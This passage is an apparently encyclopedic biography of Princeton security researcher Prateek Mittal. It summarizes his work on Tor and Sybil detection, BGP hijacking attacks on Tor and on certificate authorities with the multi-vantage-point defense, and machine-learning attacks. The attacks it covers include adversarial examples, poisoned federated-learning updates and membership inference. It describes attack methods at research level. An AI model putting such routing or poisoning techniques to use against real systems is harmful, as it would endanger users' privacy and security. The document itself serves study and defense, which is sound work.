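# Prateek Mittal: career and research, from network anonymity to machine learning security

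## Education, doctoral research and academic career

Prateek Mittal is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Princeton University who works on the security and privacy of the internet and of machine learning. His early research was on anonymous communication, which hides who is talking to whom online. He then showed how attackers can abuse internet routing against people who browse anonymously and against the organizations that certify websites. The defense he helped develop for certificates is now an industry standard. His group also studies attacks on machine learning systems, including chatbots.

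### Education and appointments

Mittal earned a B.Tech at the Indian Institute of Technology Guwahati. The usual date for the degree, 2006, comes from Coursalytics' *Prateek Mittal*, a course-directory biography. He earned a master's degree in 2010 and a doctorate in 2012 at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, according to Illinois ECE's *Prateek Mittal* (2024). Nikita Borisov, who works on internet privacy, advised him for both degrees. Mittal was then a postdoctoral fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, under the computer security researcher Dawn Song, according to Blavatnik Awards' *Prateek Mittal*.

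Mittal joined Princeton as an assistant professor in 2013. The trustees approved his promotion to associate professor, which probably took effect in July 2018. Princeton University's *Trustees approve six faculty promotions*, published in November 2018, gives the starting date as July 1 without a year, alongside other promotions dated February 2019. He became a full professor between 2022, when Princeton still described him as an associate professor, and June 2024, when it called him a professor in a prize announcement.

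### Tor, Sybil attacks and the dissertation

Encryption hides what a message contains but not the addresses, so an internet provider can see that a customer contacted a particular website, and when. Tor, a network run by volunteers, is designed to hide which user is contacting which site. A user's software picks three of the volunteers' computers, called relays, and wraps the traffic in three layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer and passes the rest on. Only the first relay receives the user's address, and only the last receives the destination's.

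This protection fails if one party runs both the first and last relays, because it can match the traffic entering the network with the traffic leaving it. Anyone may volunteer a relay, and users can't tell from relays' names whether they have different owners. An attacker can therefore run many relays under separate identities, which is called a Sybil attack. In the simplest case, where users pick relays evenly at random, an attacker with a tenth of the relays controls both ends of about one connection in a hundred, and an attacker with half the relays controls both ends of one in four.

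Mittal's dissertation, *Trustworthy and Scalable Anonymous Communication*, identifies three faults in deployed systems such as Tor: they scale poorly, they rely on a few central points of trust, and they are vulnerable to the Sybil attack. In Tor, the central point of trust is a small group of directory servers that provides every user with the list of relays. Peer-to-peer designs, in which every user also carries traffic for others, seem to avoid the scaling and trust problems. The thesis first examines existing designs of this kind. Mittal found security holes in them and traced these to basic limits of the designs. The thesis then presents new peer-to-peer protocols meant to overcome those limits.

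But without a central authority, no one can turn away false identities, and the rest of the thesis uses people's social ties to do this instead. One part presents a method for detecting false (Sybil) identities from a record of who trusts whom. Another protects distributed hash tables, which let members of a network look things up without a central index, while keeping users' social contacts private. The last part is an anonymity protocol that relies directly on a user's trusted contacts. Mittal tested the proposals with mathematical analysis, simulations, working implementations and a Facebook application.

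### Detecting false identities: SybilInfer

Mittal developed the detection method with George Danezis during an internship at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England. Danezis had earlier designed the anonymous email system Mixminion with two of Tor's three designers, and he later sat on Mittal's dissertation committee. *SybilInfer* (Danezis and Mittal, 2009) treats a social network as a graph in which each person is a node and a link joins two people who trust each other not to take part in a Sybil attack.

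An attacker can easily invent any number of people and link them to one another. Links to honest people are harder to create, because each one requires deceiving somebody or taking over an account that already has friends. However large the false region grows, comparatively few links therefore connect it to the honest region. The honest region has no such bottleneck, so a random walk from friend to friend becomes almost independent of its starting point after a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. Mathematicians call such a graph fast mixing. Danezis and Mittal assumed that social networks have this property, based on earlier studies of real ones.

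Conductance measures the bottleneck. For a set of people X, it is the probability that a walk currently in X will leave X on its next step. A set with few links to the rest of the graph has low conductance, and a fast-mixing graph has no large set with low conductance. Finding the lowest-conductance set exactly is computationally infeasible, so SybilInfer estimates the probability that any given set is the honest one.

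It starts by running a number of short random walks from every node and keeping only the first and last node of each. Ordinarily popular people would attract more of the walks. To even this out, a walk moves from person i to friend j with probability min(1/dᵢ, 1/dⱼ), where d is the number of friends each has. In a network of |V| people with no attack, a walk then ends at any particular person with probability close to 1/|V|. Under attack, a walk that starts in the honest region ends at a particular honest person slightly more often, with probability 1/|V| + E. The surplus E is the signal. For a candidate set X, the algorithm counts the walks that stay inside X, leave it, enter it or remain outside. The counts give the probability of seeing the recorded walks T if X were honest, and Bayes' theorem turns that into the probability that is wanted:

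P(X honest | T) = P(T | X honest) × P(X honest) / Z

Z is a sum over every possible set of people, which is too many to add up. Danezis and Mittal avoid computing it by using the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard sampling procedure that needs only ratios of probabilities, in which Z cancels. The algorithm keeps one candidate set at a time, proposes adding or removing a single person, and tends to accept changes that make the set more probable. After many rounds, it produces a sample of plausible honest sets. A person's probability of being honest is the share of those sets that include them, whereas earlier defenses gave only a yes or no for each person.

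The method requires at least one person known to be honest, because otherwise an attacker could build a mirror image of the honest network and nothing in the graph would distinguish the two. In practice, whoever runs the algorithm can use themselves as that person. The method also requires all or a large part of the friendship map, and users must treat a link as a statement of trust, which people who accept strangers as friends do not do.

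Under these assumptions, Danezis and Mittal proved that if an attacker already controls some accounts with honest friends, every false identity it attaches to them lowers the conductance of its region, however it arranges them. The extra links can only reduce the chance that a walk crosses from a compromised account to an honest friend, so in theory the attacker gains nothing by inventing identities.

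In real networks, new members have few friends, and people in clubs or small towns connect mostly with each other, so honest groups can also sit behind a bottleneck. The algorithm therefore has to tolerate some surplus E before it flags a region, and an attacker can go undetected below that threshold. In simulated networks of 1,000 people, 100 of them compromised, the attacker could add about 100 false identities unnoticed, or roughly one per compromised account. When the attacker added more, the algorithm flagged the whole region, including the 100 compromised accounts, while wrongly flagging fewer than 5 percent of honest people. A looser threshold cut the wrongly flagged share to 2 percent but let in more false identities.

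In the same kind of simulation, with 1 percent of the accounts compromised, the best earlier method, SybilLimit, let the attacker reach over 30 percent of all identities, compared with less than 5 percent for SybilInfer. Danezis and Mittal attribute the difference to how the two methods use the walks. SybilLimit works only if nearly all walks from honest people stay among honest people, while SybilInfer allows a great many to cross over and detects a faint bias in where they end. Unlike SybilLimit, SybilInfer needs the map of friendships.

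The test on real data is harder to interpret. In a sample of about 33,000 users of the blogging site LiveJournal, with no attack added, SybilInfer marked about 2,000 as suspicious. Danezis and Mittal said there was no way to find out whether these users were a real Sybil attack or simply a clique. *An Analysis of Social Network-based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath et al., 2010) gave a reason to suspect a clique. It compared the existing schemes and found that, despite their differences, they work by picking out the tightly knit community around a trusted person. If that is right, an honest user in another tightly knit community can look much like a false one, and better statistics alone will not solve the problem.

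Danezis and Mittal foresaw part of this and wanted people whom the algorithm had wrongly labeled to be able to appeal, so that it would not become an "automated social exclusion mechanism". They also said that it could stop a dishonest minority from inflating its share but could not remove that minority. For Tor, they proposed that each relay operator tell the directory servers which other operators they consider honest, and that the servers or the users run SybilInfer on the resulting graph. Tor had about 2,000 relays at the time, and their faster program could handle 30,000 nodes in seconds, so getting volunteers to vouch for one another carefully would have been harder than running the algorithm.

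### Princeton and the Center for Information Technology Policy

Besides his post in electrical and computer engineering, Mittal is an associated faculty member in Princeton's computer science department and at its Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Princeton's schools of engineering and of public and international affairs run CITP jointly. The center studies digital technologies and their place in society, hosts visiting fellows from technical and policy backgrounds, and has a technology policy clinic.

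Mittal was interim director of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) from July 1, 2022 to June 30, 2023. Princeton Computer Science's *Tech privacy expert Arvind Narayanan to lead Center for Information Technology Policy* explained that the incoming director, computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, was on sabbatical that year. The center took in nine new fellows and a graduate student in fall 2022. Karen Rouse, writing for CITP, reported that Mittal urged the fellows to set "an ambitious agenda" and to work with other parts of the university. He has since remained involved as a member of the center's steering and executive committees, according to CITP's *Prateek Mittal*.

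### Honors

Mittal received a CAREER award, the National Science Foundation's main grant for junior faculty, in 2016. In 2018 he received young investigator awards from two military research funders, the Office of Naval Research and the Army Research Office. He also received Princeton's E. Lawrence Keyes, Jr. award, which recognizes both research and teaching. Princeton Engineering's profile page, *Prateek Mittal*, links to the school's commendations for outstanding teaching. Companies including Google, IBM, Intel, Cisco and OpenAI have also funded his work.

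Mittal received the 2023 Grace Murray Hopper Award from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing. ACM gives the award for a single contribution that the winner made by the age of 35. Mittal won it for exposing a way to obtain fraudulent website certificates and for helping to develop the defense, according to Princeton Engineering's *Prateek Mittal wins ACM Grace Hopper Award*. ACM announced the award in June 2024, and many biographies give that year instead. The same certificate work made him a finalist for the Blavatnik National Awards in 2025, and he wrote in his statement for that prize that "we must bridge the gap between fundamental research and real-world deployment".

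Other honors recognize Mittal's career as a whole. ACM named him a Distinguished Member, a grade for people with at least 15 years in the profession and a significant effect on the field, as Princeton Engineering's *Prateek Mittal named ACM distinguished member* reported in February 2025. The engineering society IEEE elected him a Fellow for "contributions to privacy-preserving and secure systems, including creating societal impact", according to Princeton Engineering's *Jamieson, Mittal named IEEE Fellows*. IEEE chooses about 300 Fellows a year, less than 0.1 percent of its members. Illinois gave him its Young Alumni Achievement Award in 2024, and IIT Guwahati gave him its Distinguished Alumni Award in 2025. He and his colleagues also won an Outstanding Paper Award at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025 for a paper on the safety of language models.

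ScholarLink's *Dr. Prateek Mittal*, an aggregated profile that also dates the IEEE fellowship to 2026, credits him with the Andreas Pfitzmann student paper award at the 2026 Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS), but this is uncertain. The award goes to work written solely or mainly by a student, so the main credit would belong to a student. PETS accepted at least two papers from Mittal's group for 2026, one on getting around internet censorship, with Seungju Lee as first author, and one on website certificates, with Henry Birge-Lee as first author. It is unclear whether either paper won.

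## Internet routing attacks on Tor and on website certificates

Unlike a Sybil attacker, the companies that carry Tor's traffic can watch it without running relays, and an outsider can trick them into misrouting traffic. Mittal worked on this problem at Princeton with Jennifer Rexford, an expert on internet routing, and Yixin Sun, who led the work on Tor. By 2020, Sun had moved to the University of Virginia. That year, *Securing Internet Applications from Routing Attacks*, by Sun, Apostolaki and colleagues, surveyed such attacks on Tor, website certificates and bitcoin.

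### Why networks accept false routes

The internet consisted of more than 60,000 autonomous systems (ASes) in 2018, according to *Routing Attacks on Internet Services* (Sun, Edmundson and colleagues, 2018). An AS is a network under one operator, such as AT&T or Verizon. ASes use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share which addresses they can reach. The owner of a block of addresses announces it to neighboring networks, which add their own AS numbers to the announcement and pass it on. The announcement thus gives each network a path to the block.

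Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2023) explained in *How Effective is Multiple-Vantage-Point Domain Control Validation?* that BGP announcements carry no signature. A router can't tell from the announcement alone whether the sender owns the addresses. Someone who controls one AS, or breaks into one of its routers, can therefore announce another organization's addresses and receive its traffic.

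A false route can draw traffic from the whole internet if it covers a smaller block of addresses than the real one, because routers always prefer the more specific route. Many networks ignore announcements for blocks smaller than a /24 (256 addresses), so owners who already announce /24 blocks are mostly safe from this attack. But an attacker can also announce the same block as the owner. Each network then chooses between the two routes, mainly by its business ties and the length of the path, and only part of the internet sends its traffic to the attacker.

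In a plain hijack, the traffic stops at the attacker and connections drop. In an interception, the attacker forwards the traffic to its real destination, so connections stay up and the victim has less reason to suspect an attack.

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a set of signed records of which AS may announce which addresses, is a partial remedy. Networks that consult it can reject an announcement from the wrong AS. An attacker can still pretend to be a neighbor of the true owner, but this makes the false path longer, so other networks are less likely to choose it.

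### RAPTOR: watching Tor from the network

Researchers already knew that anyone who sees a Tor user's traffic at both ends of the connection can match the two by timing and volume. *RAPTOR* (Sun, Edmundson and colleagues, 2015) showed that many more networks can do this than earlier studies had counted.

Those studies looked for a network that saw the data itself at both ends, moving in the same direction. But internet paths often differ by direction, so a network may carry only the replies. A computer receiving a file keeps sending back short acknowledgments that contain a running count of the bytes received, which Tor's encryption leaves readable. An observer who sees only one direction at each end, whether data or acknowledgments, can therefore work out the number of bytes per second and compare the pattern near the user with the pattern near the website.

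The team tested this on its own traffic over the live Tor network. Fifty computers acted as users and 50 as web servers, and each user downloaded a 100-megabyte file from a different server at the same time. For each user, the researchers picked the server whose traffic pattern was most similar. They were right 80 percent of the time within a minute. After 300 seconds they were right 95 percent of the time, averaged over the four combinations of data and acknowledgments. In every error, the user's traffic resembled no server's, so the method found no match rather than a wrong one.

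With only 50 users, the error rates are uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for missed matches ran from 0.5 to 13.7 percent in two of the combinations and from 1.3 to 16.5 percent in the other two. The interval for false matches ran from zero to 0.15 percent. Tor has millions of users, and a rate of 0.15 percent would produce 1,500 false matches among a million candidates, so an attacker with no other clues would have a harder job than the researchers did.

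The risk of being observed also grows over time. Tor users keep the same entry relay for months, which limits their chances of picking a dishonest one, but the route to that relay changes as links fail and operators sign new contracts. Any change can add a network that can watch both ends. Sun and her colleagues traced routes daily for three weeks between networks with many Tor users, relays or destinations, covering 62,500 possible circuits. By the older method of counting, 12.8 percent of the circuits had a network that could watch both ends on the first day. Counting either direction of traffic raised this to 21.3 percent, and including three weeks of route changes raised it to 31.8 percent.

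An attacker who isn't on the route can use interception to get onto it. The team set up its own entry relay, sent the 50 users' traffic through it, and then announced a more specific route from a second location. About 35 seconds later, the traffic was arriving through that location, and no connection had dropped. The researchers matched 90 percent of users to the right server, missed 8 percent and got 2 percent wrong. They attributed the lower accuracy to the setup, in which all users shared one entry relay and many downloads ran at similar speeds.

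Real hijacks had already affected Tor. In April 2014 the Indonesian provider Indosat, which normally announced about 300 address blocks, announced more than 417,000, including some that contained a total of 44 Tor relays. The team made no claim about Indosat's intent but was surprised that neither Tor's developers nor researchers had noticed.

In a March 2015 message to Tor's developers about *RAPTOR*, Mittal (2015) called interception "particularly dangerous" because attackers can use it on demand from anywhere. He wrote that 90 percent of relays were in address blocks larger than a /24, which left them open to attacks that announce a smaller, more specific block. *RAPTOR*, however, found this for more than 90 percent of the address blocks that host relays. Mittal suggested announcing relays in /24 blocks, monitoring their routes for signs of attack and, in the long term, speeding up the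 adoption of secure routing.

### Counter-RAPTOR: choosing a safer entry relay

Smaller blocks would not have helped in the Indosat case. In *Counter-RAPTOR*, Sun, Edmundson and colleagues (2017) found that Indosat had announced the 23 blocks containing Tor relays at the same size as their owners had. This kind of attack affects only part of the internet, so users can sometimes avoid it by choosing a different relay.

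The team defined a relay's resilience for a given user as the probability that the user's traffic would still reach the relay if another AS hijacked the relay's addresses. The hosting company OVH had 339 relays with an average resilience of 0.41, so a hijack would divert a user's traffic nearly 60 percent of the time. OVH's resilience was at least 0.8 for about a fifth of the networks a user might be in and at most 0.3 for another fifth, so the safest relay depends on where the user is.

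Tor normally favors relays with high bandwidth. Counter-RAPTOR gives each possible entry relay i a weight that combines its resilience R with its bandwidth B, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

W(i) = α × R(i) + (1 − α) × B(i)

With α at 0, the choice depends on bandwidth alone, as before. With α at 1, it depends on resilience alone, and users' chance of escaping a hijack rose by an average of 36 percent across the 95 networks with the most Tor users. This gain is relative, so a 50 percent chance would become 68 percent. Giving resilience a smaller weight brought most of the benefit, with a gain of 27 percent at an α of 0.25.

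One drawback is that a user's choice of relay becomes a clue to their location, because people in different networks now prefer different relays. An attacker could also set up a relay that scores well for a particular network to attract its users. To limit both problems, the team evened out the resilience scores, as if the software first drew a tenth of the relays by resilience and then picked one of those at random. This reduced the gain at an α of 0.25 from 27 to 22 percent, and made less difference at higher values of α. Sun and her colleagues reported "minimal" loss of speed in a large emulation of Tor. They also built a system that flags suspicious announcements of relays' addresses, with an average false alarm rate of 0.19 percent.

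Princeton says that Mittal's research has influenced Tor's design, but the two papers don't identify a change that Tor made in response. They describe attacks, proposals and working prototypes.

### How a hijack produces a false certificate

The same weakness undermines encryption on ordinary websites. A browser uses a certificate to verify that it has connected to the real site. It accepts a certificate for any domain from any certificate authority (CA) it recognizes, so an attacker has to deceive only one CA.

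Before issuing a certificate, a CA checks that the applicant controls the domain. It may ask the applicant to put a file with a particular code on the website, and then fetch the file. The CA has to do this over an unprotected connection, because the site may not have a certificate yet. An attacker can apply for a certificate in the site's name and hijack the site's addresses during the check. The CA's request then goes to the attacker, who returns the expected file. The resulting certificate is technically valid, and the attacker can use it to impersonate the site and read passwords or other private data.

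The hijack can be over in minutes and needs to affect only the CA's part of the internet, so the site's owner may never notice. Artyom Gavrichenkov described the danger in theory at the Black Hat security conference in 2015, according to a history of the defense by Princeton CITP. Henry Birge-Lee, working with Mittal, Rexford and others, first demonstrated it in practice in 2017.

In the full study, *Bamboozling Certificate Authorities with BGP* (2018), Birge-Lee, Sun and colleagues carried out five kinds of routing attack against their own domain and obtained certificates from each of the five largest CAs. In a sample of 1.8 million certificates, 72 percent of the domains were in address blocks large enough for an attack from any AS. The same-size attack, which is harder to detect, would have worked from an average of 70 percent of ASes. Within about a week of the presentation, Tim Hollebeek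 of the CA DigiCert recommended the paper to other CAs in *BGP attacks on Validation* (2018).

By 2022, thieves were using the method to steal cryptocurrency. One theft caused about $2 million in direct losses, according to Google's *New security requirements adopted by HTTPS certificate industry*.

### Checking from several places

Birge-Lee and his colleagues proposed that CAs repeat the check from several distant places. If a hijack is local, some requests will still reach the real website, which doesn't have the attacker's file. On the day of the 2017 demonstration, Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit and the world's largest CA, announced plans to do this. It launched the system in February 2020. In *Multi-Perspective Validation Improves Domain Validation Security*, published that month, Aas, McCarney and Shoemaker (2020) thanked Mittal's and Rexford's research groups for their help.

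Let's Encrypt added remote checks from Oregon, Ohio and Frankfurt to the one from its main data center, and issued a certificate only if the main check and at least two remote ones succeeded. *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt*, by Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues, describes a test hijack in which the victim's server was connected through Wisconsin and the attacker's through Northeastern University in Boston. The hijack diverted the requests from the main data center and Frankfurt, so both checks passed. The requests from Oregon and Ohio reached the real server, so those checks failed and Let's Encrypt refused the certificate, which it would have issued with the main check alone.

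If the hijack had also diverted the request from Ohio, the attacker would have succeeded, because the rule allowed one remote check to fail. Let's Encrypt accepted this risk because honest applicants fail checks too. A new website's address takes time to spread across the internet, and some firewalls block a burst of checks as a suspected attack. Over 20 days in September 2020, at least one remote check failed after the main check had passed in about 1.2 percent of validations. Tolerating one failure halved the number of certificates that the remote checks blocked.

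Birge-Lee and his colleagues launched 62 test attacks from different combinations of places. A single main check stopped 48 percent, and Let's Encrypt's rule, which did not require every check to succeed, stopped 67 percent. Requiring every check to succeed would have stopped 94 percent. Mittal called the launch a "significant and critical milestone for security" in PortSwigger's *Let's Encrypt deploys domain validation technology to fight BGP hijacking risks*, and said the next step was to add more checkpoints in more varied places.

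### The Black Hat objection and Princeton's answer

Haya Shulman, a security researcher at the Fraunhofer institute in Darmstadt, presented an attack on the design at Black Hat in 2021. Before a checkpoint can fetch a file, it must ask one of the domain's nameservers for the website's address. Shulman (2021) argued in *Let's Attack Let's Encrypt* that the checkpoints came from a small fixed set and that an attacker could influence which nameserver they asked. By steering them all to the same nameserver, the attacker could make several checks little better than one.

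Shulman's team found that this worked for more than 24.5 percent of a million domains with Let's Encrypt certificates, and that an automated attack could then obtain false certificates for more than 107,000 of them. Unlike the Princeton attacks, this one didn't require control of a network on the traffic's path. Shulman concluded that the attack removed any security advantage Let's Encrypt had over other CAs.

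Grace Cimaszewski and Birge-Lee jointly led the 2023 Princeton study, with Liang Wang, Rexford and Mittal as coauthors. The team accepted part of this criticism by assuming that an attacker who could hijack the route to any one of a domain's nameservers would succeed, unless the domain had signed its address records. They left out non-BGP attacks on nameservers, arguing that CAs can block them by changing how they look up addresses. The study therefore addresses the danger of relying on one nameserver, but doesn't test Shulman's method.

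Cimaszewski and colleagues simulated same-size hijacks from 1,000 randomly chosen ASes, using data on about 1.35 million domains. They defined a domain's resilience as the share of those ASes that could not obtain a false certificate for it. Under Let's Encrypt's rule, the median was 94.6 percent if attackers could target only the website, and 75.6 percent if they could also target nameservers. Taking existing RPKI protection into account brought it back up to 88.6 percent. The team then tried other arrangements:

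| Remote checks | Failures allowed | Median resilience |
|---|---|---|
| 3, as at Let's Encrypt | 1 | 88.6% |
| 3, as at Let's Encrypt | 0 | 96.5% |
| 5, with different cloud companies | 1 | 97.5% |
| 5, with different cloud companies | 0 | 99.3% |

Requiring agreement probably helped so much because Frankfurt was the only checkpoint outside the United States, and the existing rule let the two American checkpoints override it. Getting above 99 percent also took two more checkpoints with other cloud companies, because checkpoints at the same company tend to share routes. Let's Encrypt's existing rule would have reached 99.6 percent if every network's addresses had RPKI protection, but a CA can't put that protection in place by itself.

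Let's Encrypt committed to expanding its system after the study. It was checking domains from four remote locations by March 2024, as lenaunderwood (2024) announced in *Let's Encrypt is adding two new remote perspectives for domain validation*.

### From one company's practice to an industry rule

The CA/Browser Forum, in which CAs and browser makers set common rules for certificates, voted in July 2024 to require checks from several places. All 22 CAs that voted supported the requirement, and no browser maker opposed it, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024). Google staff had proposed the change, drawing on Princeton's research. Princeton, which was not a member of the forum, granted a free worldwide license to its work on the method. A later vote, CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SMC010* (2024), extended the checks to certificates for email.

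The rule, *Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration*, is taking effect in stages. From March 15, 2025, CAs had to check from at least two remote places but could still issue a certificate if the results disagreed. Since September 15, 2025, they have had to refuse to issue one if more than one remote check fails. The minimum number of remote checks rose to three in March 2026 and four in June, and will rise to five on December 15, 2026. The remote places must be at least 500 kilometers apart.

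The early minimum was weaker than Let's Encrypt's 2020 system because it required only two remote checks and allowed one to fail, so an attacker had to defeat only the main check and one other. A system with five checks and one allowed failure is much closer to the arrangement that scored 97.5 percent in the Princeton simulations. That score depended on well-chosen sites at different cloud companies, and the best arrangement with a single company scored 94.6 percent.

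Smaller CAs also needed software. Let's Encrypt had written its program around its own systems, Google's ran on Google's infrastructure, and using Cloudflare's service meant depending on an outside company. *Announcing the Open Multi-Perspective Issuance Corroboration Project*, by Birge-Lee, Cimaszewski and colleagues including Mittal and Wang, introduced a project to build a free version that any CA could run in its own cloud account. According to Google, some CAs were using the software, Open MPIC, by the first deadline in March 2025.

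## The move into machine learning security

By 2017, the year his team first obtained a false certificate, Mittal was also publishing on attacks against machine learning. His paper that year with Arjun Bhagoji and Daniel Cullina was about protecting classifiers, the programs that sort inputs such as images into categories. According to Princeton University, his grant on adversarial learning ran from July 2018 to June 2021. A National Science Foundation (NSF) project on secure federated learning, in which many devices train a model together, followed from October 2022 to September 2026, with a partner grant at Duke University.

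Mittal continued his network research during these years, including his work on routing and certificates. Another NSF grant, on measuring and getting around internet censorship, ran from August 2017 to July 2021. In 2025 he published a study of tracking in the messaging app WeChat and several papers on machine learning.

In an October 2020 episode of a Princeton podcast, *How artificial intelligence can be turned against us*, Aaron Nathans asked Mittal why anyone would attack machine learning. Mittal replied that developers had historically assumed no adversary was present, while the technology was spreading into cars, communication systems and social media. He didn't say why he had taken up the subject.

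### Adversarial examples and poisoned models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Mittal's group made fake restaurant signs with splotches of extra color, and a road-sign classifier of the kind used in self-driving cars misclassified them as stop signs. The team presented the work in May 2018, according to Princeton Engineering's *Protecting smart machines from smart attacks*. In the podcast, Mittal said he knew of no real accident caused this way, but he mentioned a test by the security company McAfee in which a car's autopilot read a 35 mile-per-hour sign as 85.

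An attacker can also interfere earlier, while the model is still learning. In federated learning, each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's data and sends back only the updated model, so the data stay private. Bhagoji, then Mittal's doctoral student, worked with Mittal and two IBM researchers to study how a dishonest participant could send back a corrupted update to make the shared model misclassify images the attacker chose. Their 2019 test used a model that distinguished sandals from sneakers.

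Vikash Sehwag, another of Mittal's graduate students, worked on inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a picture of a car given to a model trained only on cats and dogs. A model should reject such an input, but Mittal said that none of the existing methods his group had tested did so reliably.

### The lowest possible error

By 2019 researchers had proposed many defenses against adversarial examples, and stronger attacks had defeated most of them. It was unclear how much of this was due to flaws in the defenses and how much was unavoidable. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) worked out the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve against a given attacker.

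They considered two equally likely classes and an attacker who can change each input by a limited amount. If two inputs from different classes are close enough, the attacker can turn both into the same input. The classifier has to give that input a single label, so it will be wrong in one of the two cases.

To find out how much error this forces, one pairs the members of the two classes with each other. A pair costs 0 if the attacker can make its members coincide and 1 otherwise. If C is the lowest average cost of any such pairing, then

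lowest possible error = ½ × (1 − C)

Finding the best pairing is a problem in optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that began with the question of how to move material at the least cost.

Suppose class A consists of points at 0 and 10 on a line, class B consists of points at 1 and 20, all four are equally likely, and the attacker can move any point by up to 1. The attacker can make 0 and 1 coincide, but no other pair from different classes. The lowest-cost pairing matches 0 with 1, at a cost of 0, and 10 with 20, at a cost of 1. C is therefore ½, and every classifier must be wrong at least a quarter of the time under attack. A classifier that labels everything below 15 as A and everything else as B achieves this minimum, because it gets only the point at 1 wrong. Without an attacker, a classifier could get all four points right.

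Bhagoji and his colleagues proved that some classifier always reaches this minimum if it can use any rule. For a narrower family, such as neural networks of a certain design, the formula gives a lower bound that even the best classifier in the family may not reach.

They then compared this minimum error rate with the error rates of real classifiers on three standard image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10). They took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in each collection and computed the optimal pairing. They trained neural networks on adversarial examples, which was the leading defense at the time. The networks made more errors than the minimum, and the gap widened as the attacker grew stronger, especially for the photographs. Beyond a certain attack strength, the training did not work at all.

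The size of the gap is uncertain. The team used one attack method on the networks, and a stronger one might have caused more errors and widened the gap. But the minimum applies only to the sampled images. A larger sample would probably contain more close pairs, which would raise the minimum and narrow the gap.

The paper also explains why robustness can reduce ordinary accuracy. An attacker who can change every feature of an input by a small amount can erase the weak clues, so a robust classifier has to ignore them, even though they are useful when nobody has tampered with the input. For two classes that follow bell curves, the team showed that the best classifier can depend on the attacker's strength, so the same classifier isn't always best both with and without an attack.

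The theory covered only two classes at a time, and the team planned to extend it to more. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) built on this work with further bounds from optimal transport. Cullina did the research at Princeton but had moved to Pennsylvania State University by the time the paper appeared. In 2020, Bhagoji completed a Princeton thesis on the role of data geometry in adversarial machine learning, and was still publishing with Mittal and Sehwag on robust training in 2025.

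### When robust training reveals private data

Training a classifier on adversarial examples can also expose the people whose data it learned from. In a membership inference attack, someone with access to a model tries to determine whether a particular record was in its training data. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, correctly identifying a person's record as training data reveals that they were a patient there.

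Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so a simple attack is to guess that an example was in the training set whenever the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) used this attack on models trained with six defenses. Liwei Song was Mittal's graduate student, and Reza Shokri was at the National University of Singapore.

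The team also devised two attacks specifically against robust models. One turns the record into an adversarial example and checks the model's confidence on it. A robust model usually withstands alterations to its training examples but often fails on altered versions of new ones, which makes the two easier to tell apart. The other attack applies to defenses that can calculate a lower limit on the model's confidence under any permitted alteration, and it uses that limit.

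Half of the records in each test came from the training data, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The table gives the accuracy of the best attack on an ordinary model and on the robust model that leaked the most.

| Images | Ordinary model | Leakiest robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Faces (Yale Face) | 55.9% | 76.1% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 57.4% | 75.7% |

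The leak, measured as the improvement over guessing, grew by a factor of about 4.5 for faces, 2 for clothing and 3.5 for photographs. These are worst-case figures, because the team chose the threshold that worked best. A real attacker would have to estimate it, for example by training similar models.

Song and colleagues attributed the leak to robust training, which trains a model to give the same answer for every small alteration of an example. This can be done only for the examples in the training set, so each of them has more influence on the finished model. On CIFAR-10, one robust model correctly classified 96 percent of altered training images but only 47 percent of altered new ones. When the team removed individual images and retrained, the robust model's confidence in those images changed more than the ordinary model's did.

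Models with stronger protection also leaked more. As the team increased the alterations that the CIFAR-10 model had to withstand, in two steps, to four times their original size, the attack's accuracy rose from 66.5 percent to 72.4 percent and then to 75.7 percent.

On the clothing images, however, the three defenses that come with a mathematical guarantee, out of the six tested, leaked less than the ordinary model, and attacks on them were right at most 52.7 percent of the time. The models trained with these defenses had learned their training data poorly, so they had less to leak. To check this explanation, the team used one of the three defenses to train a model on a fifth of CIFAR-10, which a model could learn more easily. The attack's accuracy rose to as much as 78.5 percent, compared with 71.5 percent for an ordinary model trained on the same images.

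In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) found that other researchers' defenses against membership inference were less effective than their designers had reported. They also introduced a score for the risk to each individual record, since an average can hide a few people at high risk. Google added their tests to TensorFlow Privacy, its software library for private machine learning.

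### Proven protection against altered patches

Many adversarial examples involve faint changes across a whole image, which are hard to make in the physical world. A patch attack changes one small area as much as the attacker likes, so a printed sticker is enough. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), all then at Princeton, presented a defense with a proof that covers every patch up to a chosen size, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defense works.

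The defense covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, and runs an ordinary classifier on the result. The patch's location is unknown, so the masks must overlap enough that at least one hides the patch completely wherever it is. If each mask is shifted s pixels from the last and the patch is p pixels wide, the masks must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. The standard setup uses 36 masks in a six-by-six grid. On an image 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2 percent of the area, and each mask is 64 pixels wide.

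In the first round, the classifier labels the image 36 times, once under each mask. If all the labels agree, the defense returns that label. If they disagree, the defense takes each mask that produced a minority label and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all the labels under the two masks match the minority label, the defense returns it. If no minority label passes this test, the defense returns the majority label from the first round.

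The guarantee applies to any image that the classifier labels correctly, before an attack, under every combination of two masks. Suppose an attacker then adds a patch to a picture of a dog to make it look like a cat. The defense could go wrong in three ways, and the proof rules out each of them:

- The first round can't agree on "cat", because one mask hides the patch and the classifier then sees a dog.
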